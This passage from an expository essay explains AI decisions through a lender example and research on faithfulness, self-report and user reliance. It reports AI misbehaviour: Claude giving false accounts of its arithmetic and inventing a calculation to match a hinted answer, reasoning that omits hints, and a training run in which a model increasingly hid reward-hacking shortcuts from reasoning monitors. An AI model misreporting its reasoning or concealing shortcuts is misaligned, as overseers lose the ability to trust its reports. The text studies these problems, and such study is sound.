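Research on these models' internals gives Dennett's side some support. In the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku functioned partly like a belief about which state the question concerned. But a person who believes that Dallas is in Texas can use that belief in many situations, such as planning a trip or correcting a friend, and an experiment on one prompt cannot show that the model uses its representation as widely.

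Explaining a language model's behavior by its goals is easier to justify when the model works as an agent. If a command fails, the agent will often try a different one to complete the same task. An explainer can then say that the agent edited a file to make a test pass, and check this against the task and the agent's other steps. The agent's own written reasons are weaker evidence, because language models can give fluent but false accounts of themselves.

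Whether a model understands anything remains disputed, but an explainer can avoid the dispute by choosing words that imply less. For example, an experiment can confirm the statement "The model represented the state as Texas, and this affected its answer", and few listeners will find it much harder to follow than "the model believed".

### Using the listener's own concepts

Even a literal description can fail if it relies on concepts that the listener doesn't use. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied this problem with software that detects fake product reviews. Explanations of such software usually highlight the words that pushed the classifier towards "fake" or "genuine", but the highlighting often looks arbitrary because both kinds of review contain much the same words.

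The researchers first asked ten people to think aloud while they judged reviews. They trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and were suspicious of contradictions, studio-quality photos and repeated urging to buy. Opinions on emotion were mixed. One participant took repeated words as a sign of real excitement but distrusted too much optimism.

The researchers then wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which had to classify a review, name at least two or three cues, state how a person would perceive each one, and explain how that affected the classification. A second set of instructions turned the result into a short explanation for an online shopper. For one review, the explanation pointed out that the writer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, as if someone had stitched two reviews together.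 The rival explanation showed the same review with coloured words.

In the main study, 166 people compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), where 0 meant no difference:

| What participants compared | Average |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
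| Help in deciding | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants strongly preferred the written explanations, but their ratings don't show six separate advantages. The ratings for satisfaction and understanding were almost perfectly correlated, so participants were probably expressing a general liking for the written explanations. The researchers also collected only opinions and did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting fakes.

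A more serious problem is that the written explanations had little connection to how the classifier worked. Naveed and colleagues state that their instructions to ChatGPT did not aim to reproduce its decision logic, so it may have classified the review as fake because of something other than the two presents. The highlighting came from a different classifier, so the study compared explanations of two systems. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study does not show how many participants would have believed an equally fluent explanation of a mistake. The second set of instructions had asked for a "convincing" explanation.

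Familiar concepts can also be wrong. One of the ten people interviewed believed that fake reviews were long and polished until seeing the correct classifications. An explanation that repeats such a belief will be easy to accept but make the listener's judgement worse. A lender that knows applicants worry about their income is similarly tempted to explain its decisions in terms of income.

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and argue that an explanation must meet two requirements. Model-fit means that it makes the system's decision procedure understandable and checkable. World-fit means that it connects the decision to evidence people can assess in the work they are doing, such as deciding whether to trust a review. Word highlighting, which is meant to provide model-fit, did badly on world-fit. The written explanations did well on world-fit but fell short on model-fit.

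Martens and colleagues had argued that people confuse the question about the model with the question about the applicant's life. Participants in the fake-review study wanted answers to both kinds of question, and often didn't separate them. An explainer can answer each separately: "The model lowered your score because of a missed payment in March. Here is the agency's record of that payment." Some participants suggested a similar combination, a short written reason with the words it refers to highlighted. That would help only if those words affected the classification.

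### Explanation as conversation

Two people can ask the same question with different gaps in their knowledge, so an explainer needs to know more than what listeners in general understand. Hilton based his model of explanation on this point. In his view, an explainer first diagnoses why something happened and then conveys it to someone. The second stage is a conversation and follows conversational rules. It aims to resolve a puzzle in the listener's mind, so telling her a true cause she already knows doesn't help her.

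For the rules, Hilton turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who had proposed four maxims that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. They translate readily into rules for a lender's letters:

| Maxim | What Grice asked of speakers | Rule for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Cite a cause only after checking that the model used it |
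| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | Leave out what the applicant already knows |
| Relation | Be relevant | Answer the contrast she is asking about |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Write "you missed a payment in March", not "adverse repayment indicator" |

There is evidence that people follow the maxim of quantity when they explain things. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The participants explained the assault to someone they believed knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They adjusted their explanations to the listener, choosing unusual factors that the listener seemed not to know.

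Saying too much wastes the listener's time and can also mislead. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants heard that someone had picked the facts at random. People apparently assume that a speaker mentions facts because they matter. A letter that lists every input variable could therefore make the decisive one seem less important than it was.

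Saying too little can mislead, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid, as Grice pointed out. If a guest's only comment on a meal is that it was healthy, listeners will infer that it didn't taste good. An applicant whose refusal letter gives only the reason "your income was too low" might get a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of a missed payment that the letter left out.

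In a conversation, people can also dispute an explanation and get a reply, which a letter doesn't allow. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in explanations back up a claim instead of naming a cause. Their example is "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who has felt the water, but to someone who doubts that the water is hot, it is an argument that it must be. In the same way, "because you missed a payment" explains a refusal only to an applicant who agrees that she missed one.

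### How the second answer depends on the first

The applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scored −0.3, below the 0 she needs. When she asks why she was refused, the lender says it was because of the missed payment, without which she would have scored 0.2. She replies that she can't change that now and asks what else would help. The lender tells her that an income of €37,500 would be enough.

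This second answer makes sense only because of the first. She and the lender have established that the missed payment stays on her record, so the lender calculates the income she would need with that payment included. If she had objected that she paid on time, the lender would have needed to tell her the date of the payment and how to correct the record. Once the record was corrected, her present income would be enough. A program that treated each question as new might tell her about the missed payment again.

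Programs that keep track of a conversation go back to the early 1990s. Miller describes Alison Cawsey's system EDGE, which explained complex subjects step by step. It used assumptions about what the user knew and planned each part of the explanation based on what had come before. A system by Moore and Paris also recorded each statement's intended effect on the listener, so that it could try something else after a misunderstanding. The evidence for such systems was limited. Cawsey, for example, tried hers on a small group of people without a formal comparison.

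In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) set out to base a protocol on how people talk. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each part of the dialogues by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument, and worked out which types of part followed which.

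In the resulting protocol, a dialogue opens with a question or an explanation. The explainer can answer a question or first ask what the explainee means. The explainee can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute a claim. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, after which the two return to the original topic. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

The researchers tested the protocol with 14 people who played *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eyes to predict their next moves, and the player could discuss these predictions in a chat window. In one dialogue, the program predicted that the opponent would build towards Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh, and the program described a route from there that the opponent had looked at repeatedly. The player said the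 opponent was instead heading for El Paso. The program then agreed, because the opponent's gaze had moved there.

Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol, and the other five did not because moves overlapped. This is weaker support for the protocol than it seems. A hidden person wrote the program's messages according to the protocol, so only the players could depart from it. The protocol also allows most of what people normally do in a conversation. Madumal and colleagues did not compare it with another protocol or measure whether the players understood the predictions better.

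It also accepts "I see" as the end of an explanation. The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed that the explainer should then test the listener with a new question, because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it. The lender could ask the applicant whether she thinks an income of €35,000 would be enough, now that she knows the missed payment still counts. She might feel she was being examined, but a wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding before she applied again.

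### When people don't want an explanation

All of this assumes that the listener wants an explanation. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that researchers too often take this for granted. It applies a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. If the overall estimate is negative, they avoid the information, and if it is zero, they are indifferent.

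Biases can distort each of these estimates. People who overestimate their control over events may keep asking why a program predicts a bad outcome, although nothing they learn will let them prevent it. Other biases can make people miss an explanation when it matters most. Users of a financial planning assistant may skip the section on its limitations because reading it would make them anxious. Others may trust a system that is usually right and see no point in checking it, or think after a few weeks that they already know how it works.

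Giving everyone more explanations does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an AI agent helps someone draft a document and explains every step, including the alternatives it considered. The user spends so much time reading the explanations that they never finish the document. Miller similarly worried that explaining every decision becomes more distracting over time, because regular users are surprised less often.

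Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a framework and invented examples, but no new experiment. They leave open when an agent should explain itself. An explanation before it acts may be too much to take in, one during the task interrupts the user, and one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. The lender could apply their three motives by beginning a refusal letter with what the applicant can correct or change. She may not want to read about her failings, but that opening gives her a good reason to read the letter. The lender also has to keep the details, even if she doesn't ask for them at first, because she may later want to contest the decision.

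### When colleagues do the explaining

In many workplaces, people get explanations from a colleague. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes this in two German-led case studies, one at a car manufacturer and one at a pump manufacturer. Both cover predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to warn of breakdowns.

At the pump company, a machine-learning system looks for unusual patterns in data from customers' pumps. When it reports one, data analysts help the service technicians see which combination of readings triggered the warning. The technicians know the pumps, so they can judge whether the pattern indicates a problem or is just rare, but neither group could explain the warning alone. Someone then has to tell the customer what is happening and what to do about it, in terms they can use.

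The car manufacturer was still testing its system, which gave many false warnings, so an operator had to inspect the machine each time and sometimes consult other specialists. An operator who overrides a warning also has to explain the decision to the service team. Herrmann emphasises that these conversations take time, and that managers have to allow for it during normal work. An operator who has only two minutes for each warning won't have time to read even a good explanation.

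Some researchers want AI systems to join these meetings as teammates and defend their warnings. Herrmann thinks this is possible now that language models can hold a conversation, but distinguishes taking part in a discussion from having a social position in the team. The software can give reasons to expect a bearing to fail, but people have to make the final decision and answer for it. A lender has the same reason to write "we refused your application" even if a model produced the score.

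Herrmann's evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, and some of the arrangements he describes were only ideas that employees had considered. He did not measure whether explanations from colleagues led to better repairs. But the cases show that several people can together complete an explanation that starts with a short message on a screen.

Once the pump company's staff understood why the machine-learning system had reported a pattern, they also wrote a rule for it in their older, rule-based software. This makes later alarms easier to explain, because when the pattern appears again, the software can display the rule that triggered the alarm. The rule accurately explains the new alarm, but it is only a guess at what the machine-learning system responded to the first time.

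## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

The pump company's new rule made sense to its technicians, but that isn't evidence that the machine-learning system had used anything like it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on a false account of the program's reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst outcome.

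People can't test an explanation's faithfulness by reading and rating it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Ratings therefore measure plausibility. Comparing the explanation with one a person wrote for the same case also measures plausibility, because it rewards the explanation for matching how a person would have decided.

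Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

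### Why pleasing people can make explanations less true

Suppose a lender trains a program to write letters explaining loan refusals, and the goal is for applicants to rate the letters highly. Of 100 refusals, low income caused 60 and missed payments caused 40. Whether or not the letters are true, applicants rate those that cite income 4.5 out of 5 on average and those that cite missed payments 3.5. True letters would average 4.1. The program can raise the average to 4.5 by citing income every time, but 40 of the letters would then be false.

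*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a mismatch of incentives when an explainer aims to be convincing. The explainer is then no longer working towards what the explainee needs, so pursuing plausibility becomes an ethical issue.

Some evidence suggests that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible, although many researchers believe that the two trade off against each other. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared several explanation methods on language tasks and concluded that developers could probably optimise for both at once. However, it measured plausibility by how closely explanations resembled GPT-4's. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, but the sample was small and another language model judged the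 plausibility. A correlation across models also doesn't show how training one model to give more convincing explanations would affect their faithfulness.

The lender can avoid the problem by establishing the causes first and using people's preferences only to choose which ones to cite. The letter is still true if the lender cites the more unusual of two real causes.

### People misreport their own reasons

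People also give convincing but false explanations of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

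In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

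Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third said his hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

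Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements from general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than observing them. Latané and Darley's research on emergencies fits this theory. They found that people are less likely to help when others are present, yet their participants always denied this influence. Outsiders who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that other people's presence would make no difference. If the participants had been observing their own minds, they should have done better than the outsiders. Under this theory, people can still report a cause correctly when the real cause happens to be one they find plausible.

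Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows, finding clear evidence that its participants had some access to their reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was cited very often but no experimental research programme had continued its work. Wilson and Dunn's research review, *Self-Knowledge*, describes much of the mind as closed to introspection, including processes involved in perception and attitudes.

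A program trained on explanations that people have written can learn which reasons people usually cite without learning anything about what caused the model's output, or even what caused the people's own decisions.

### Changing the cited cause

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a check be able to refute the explanation. The simplest such check is to change the cited cause and run the model again. If a lender's letter cites a short time in the current job, the lender can increase that number and see whether the score changes. If no value changes the score, the letter is wrong.

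A single change can miss a real cause, though. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a missed payment, and the letter cites the missed payment. The lender can run one test that removes the missed payment but leaves the low income, and another that keeps the missed payment but replaces the low income with a good one.

| What the model refuses people for | Missed payment removed | Only the missed payment kept |
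|---|---|---|
| Having both conditions | Approved | Approved |
| Having either condition | Refused | Refused |
| Low income alone | Refused | Approved |

The first test can't distinguish the second row from the third, so a lender that ran only this test might conclude that the missed payment was irrelevant when it was enough by itself for a refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the equivalent tests for text. Researchers erase the words an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, which they call comprehensiveness. They also keep only those words and measure how close the output stays to the original, which they call sufficiency.

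Both tests are harder to interpret for text than for a loan application. A sentence with half its words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the sentence is broken. Highlighting also treats each word as contributing separately, but in "not bad", each word's effect depends on the other.

### Randomising the model

Another check is to change the model while keeping the input the same. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly had the most influence on an image classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and generated the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects how the network classifies images should look very different afterward, but some popular methods produced almost the same map as before.

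Those maps had looked convincing because they traced the outline of the object, where a person would look. But an ordinary edge-detection program draws similar outlines without using the classifier. A letter-writing program that attributes every refusal to missed payments would fail in the same way, because it would write the same letters after someone scrambled the credit model.

Passing the randomisation test proves little. A program that highlighted pixels at random would pass, because it would draw a new map every time. The test can expose an explanation that ignores the model, but it can't detect one that depends on the model in the wrong way.

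Researchers then had a similar dispute about attention patterns, which many had treated as a ready-made explanation of which words a language model had used. Jain and Wallace looked for different patterns that would lead to the same prediction, which would mean that the original pattern was not the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this approach and trained whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, though they also argued that some attention patterns carry useful information. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a method its designers call "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other.

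The 2018 result still matters for newer tools that describe a model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites it to argue that such descriptions should predict what the model will do when researchers change its internals. Testing those predictions requires examining the model's internal computation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The team that traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked the model for 36 + 59. It answered 95. The attribution graph, the diagram of contributions that circuit tracing produces, contained two main paths:

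1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer, because the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied with the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph did not show this procedure. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5, but it did not carry the 1.

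The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through gradient descent, which reduced its errors using whatever method worked. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly gave the reason that people usually give.

The graph is incomplete and comes from a substitute for the model, so the researchers also tested the last-digit path by changing it. They had the model complete the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted 1995, partly because of a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

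The addition case also shows a weakness in tests based only on outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the carrying method would be a perfect explanation, because it always gives the right sum.

### When written reasoning leaves out a hint

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model reads it as it continues. The text can still be unfaithful. The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it had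 worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5.

When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning changed each time to reach the suggested one. In an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated it and reached the correct answer whatever they suggested. Changing the suggested answer therefore showed which reasoning was faithful, at least in these two hand-picked examples.

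Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what caused its answer, across many questions, without tracing the model's internal computation. They ask each question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, someone relying on the reasoning would not have learned that the hint changed the answer.

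Training can make this worse. More recent figures, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade in training without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

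| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour was improving. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that training on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, although each condition had only one run.

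As with the lender's problem with ratings, training on how an explanation looks changes the explanation, but the behaviour it should describe can stay the same or get worse.

### What a language model can report

A model that misdescribes how it adds may still report other things correctly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which things it can report correctly. The paper borrows its central idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, while a small selection of information becomes available to all of them for speech and deliberate reasoning.

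To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the model's activations would affect the words that the model produces now or later:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

- h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one.
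- The fraction measures how much the second changes for a small change in the first. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts.
- W is the table with which the model turns its final activations into a score for every word, and "norm" rescales the numbers before that step.

The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to say in general, even if it never says them in this text. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few such words can account for. It typically holds about 25 words at a time and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

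This small part largely determined what the model reported. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. In a larger test, they split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

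The model also used the J-space for reasoning that it didn't write down. When it was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

Other processes went on without it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish with various tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

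| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks but affected only the first two. Finding a concept in the lens therefore does not show that the model used it for the task. As with any other cited cause, someone has to change the concept and see what happens.

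A second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the text and broke the lines in about the right place, but no line length appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear in the lens, and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed the answer to 65. So a model can correctly answer a question about its task using information in a form that the task did not depend on. A correct answer about line length would not show how the model chose where to break the line.

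When the researchers removed the ten strongest words from the J-space at each token, the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at two-step reasoning and summaries. Anthropic says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which slightly overstates the result. The model coped much better with mathematical problems when it could write out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps took over some of the J-space's function, which would mean that this kind of written reasoning helps the model reach its answer.

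The boundary between reportable and automatic processes is still rough. The lens detects only concepts that fit into a single token, and its creators call it approximate and incomplete. For example, swaps worked poorly for number words, which may mean that the model handles small numbers automatically or that the lens doesn't represent them well. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the findings from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they discussed the findings with an Anthropic researcher while the paper reporting them was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

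The findings suggest that a model's reports about its intermediate results deserve more trust than its reports about its method. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A report that it had reached 21 and then 42 could be faithful, even if the model could not report how it added 4 and 17.

### Omissions and falsehoods

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation of the model, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, to determine when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs.

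A single score for faithfulness would mix up two faults, however. An explanation can leave out a cause, or it can make a claim that is untrue. Take the lender whose score is 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × missed payments − 1, and the applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment, who scored −0.3:

| Statement in the letter | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Your missed payment led to the refusal." | Without it, the score is 0.2 | True, but omits income |
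| "Your income played no part." | At €37,500, the score is 0 | False |
| "Your short time in your job counted against you." | The model doesn't use this variable | False |

The lender can test each statement by running the model again, so it has no excuse for the false ones. A method that gets 95 letters out of 100 right still gets five applicants' letters wrong, so the lender should check every letter rather than rely on the average. For a large language model, such checks take more work and leave more doubt, and an explainer may have to qualify an explanation with "probably".

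Omissions are unavoidable, but some are worse than others. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was false. An account that mentioned only getting the last digit from 6 and 9 would have been true, though it left out the estimate of the sum. Reasoning that leaves out a hint is harder to classify because it can also include a falsehood, such as presenting 0.8 as the result of a calculation that never took place. Even a complete list of inputs with their Shapley values leaves out how the inputs combine.

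The worst omissions lead the applicant to a false conclusion. If the letter cites only the missed payment, she may conclude that she will be approved once it is off her record. But if her income has fallen to €24,000 by then, she will score −0.04 and the lender will refuse her again. The lender can prevent this misunderstanding by adding that, without the missed payment, she would still need an income of at least €25,000.

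## Testing whether the explanation helps people

A letter can describe the model accurately and still mislead its reader. The applicant might read "without the missed payment, you would still need an income of at least €25,000" and conclude that €25,000 is enough even with the missed payment on her record. Running the model again can't reveal this misunderstanding, so the lender has to test the letter on people.

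The right test depends on what the reader has to do. An applicant needs to know what to correct, change or contest. In many workplaces, a model only advises a loan officer or doctor, who makes the decision. An explanation helps these people if they accept more of the model's correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

### What researchers can measure

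| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation | The explanation may be false or useless |
| Felt understanding | People rate how well they understand the model | They may be mistaken |
| Prediction | People guess the model's next output | They can guess correctly for the wrong reason, or fail to notice that the output is wrong |
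| Error detection | Researchers include wrong outputs and count how many people reject | Someone who rejects everything catches every error |
| Joint decision | Researchers compare people's final decisions with the right answers | Gains and losses can cancel out in the average |

These measures often give different results. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people thought they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so people's reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

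### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's feeling that they understand something is especially weak evidence that they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they realised how little they knew when they tried to explain the devices.

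Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for simple facts and for procedures such as baking biscuits. Among the devices, people overrated their understanding most when many of the parts were visible, perhaps because they mistook what they could see for something they knew.

An explanation also makes some of a model's parts visible, so it could produce the same illusion. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites experiments in which people who read explanations became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. If an applicant agrees that she understands her refusal, that may show only that the letter reads well. The lender would learn more by asking her a test question of the kind Walton proposed.

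### When higher trust changes nothing

Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. The officer either accepts the advice or does the opposite. Adding an explanation has these effects:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 92 |
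| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With the explanation, the officer makes no more correct decisions, although accepting the advice 12 more times could look like a gain in trust. The explanation prevents six rejections of right advice but causes six acceptances of wrong advice. Under-reliance, the share of right advice that the officer rejects, falls from 12.5% to 5%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts, rises from 50% to 80%. The AI alone would also have made 80 correct decisions, so the officer is no more accurate than the AI, with or without the explanation.

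The gain and the harm cancel only because there are two possible decisions. If the officer could also offer a smaller loan, rejecting wrong advice might lead to another wrong decision. If that happened half the time, the number of correct decisions would rise from 75 to 78, and the explanation would help a little. The cost of each error also matters, because six bad loans could easily lose the lender more than six good customers would have earned it.

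### Clear models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. The model calculated a weighted sum of either two input variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. With one exception, both models predicted the same price for every flat, so only the presentation differed.

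The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. After some practice, the others guessed what the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. They were also slightly more confident in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-variable model. But they did not follow it more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were.

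The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented it to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

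The other two experiments suggest that the weights gave participants too much to take in. When participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, those who later saw the weights corrected its errors better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that a flat was unusual, the difference between participants who saw the weights and those who didn't almost disappeared. A loan officer busy following a formula could similarly overlook an income typed with an extra zero.

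### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that studies reporting better decisions with explanations had used an AI that did better alone than the people it was helping. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI, but the AI scored 87% by itself. This is a weakness because any explanation that persuades people to agree with a more accurate AI will improve their results.

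Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

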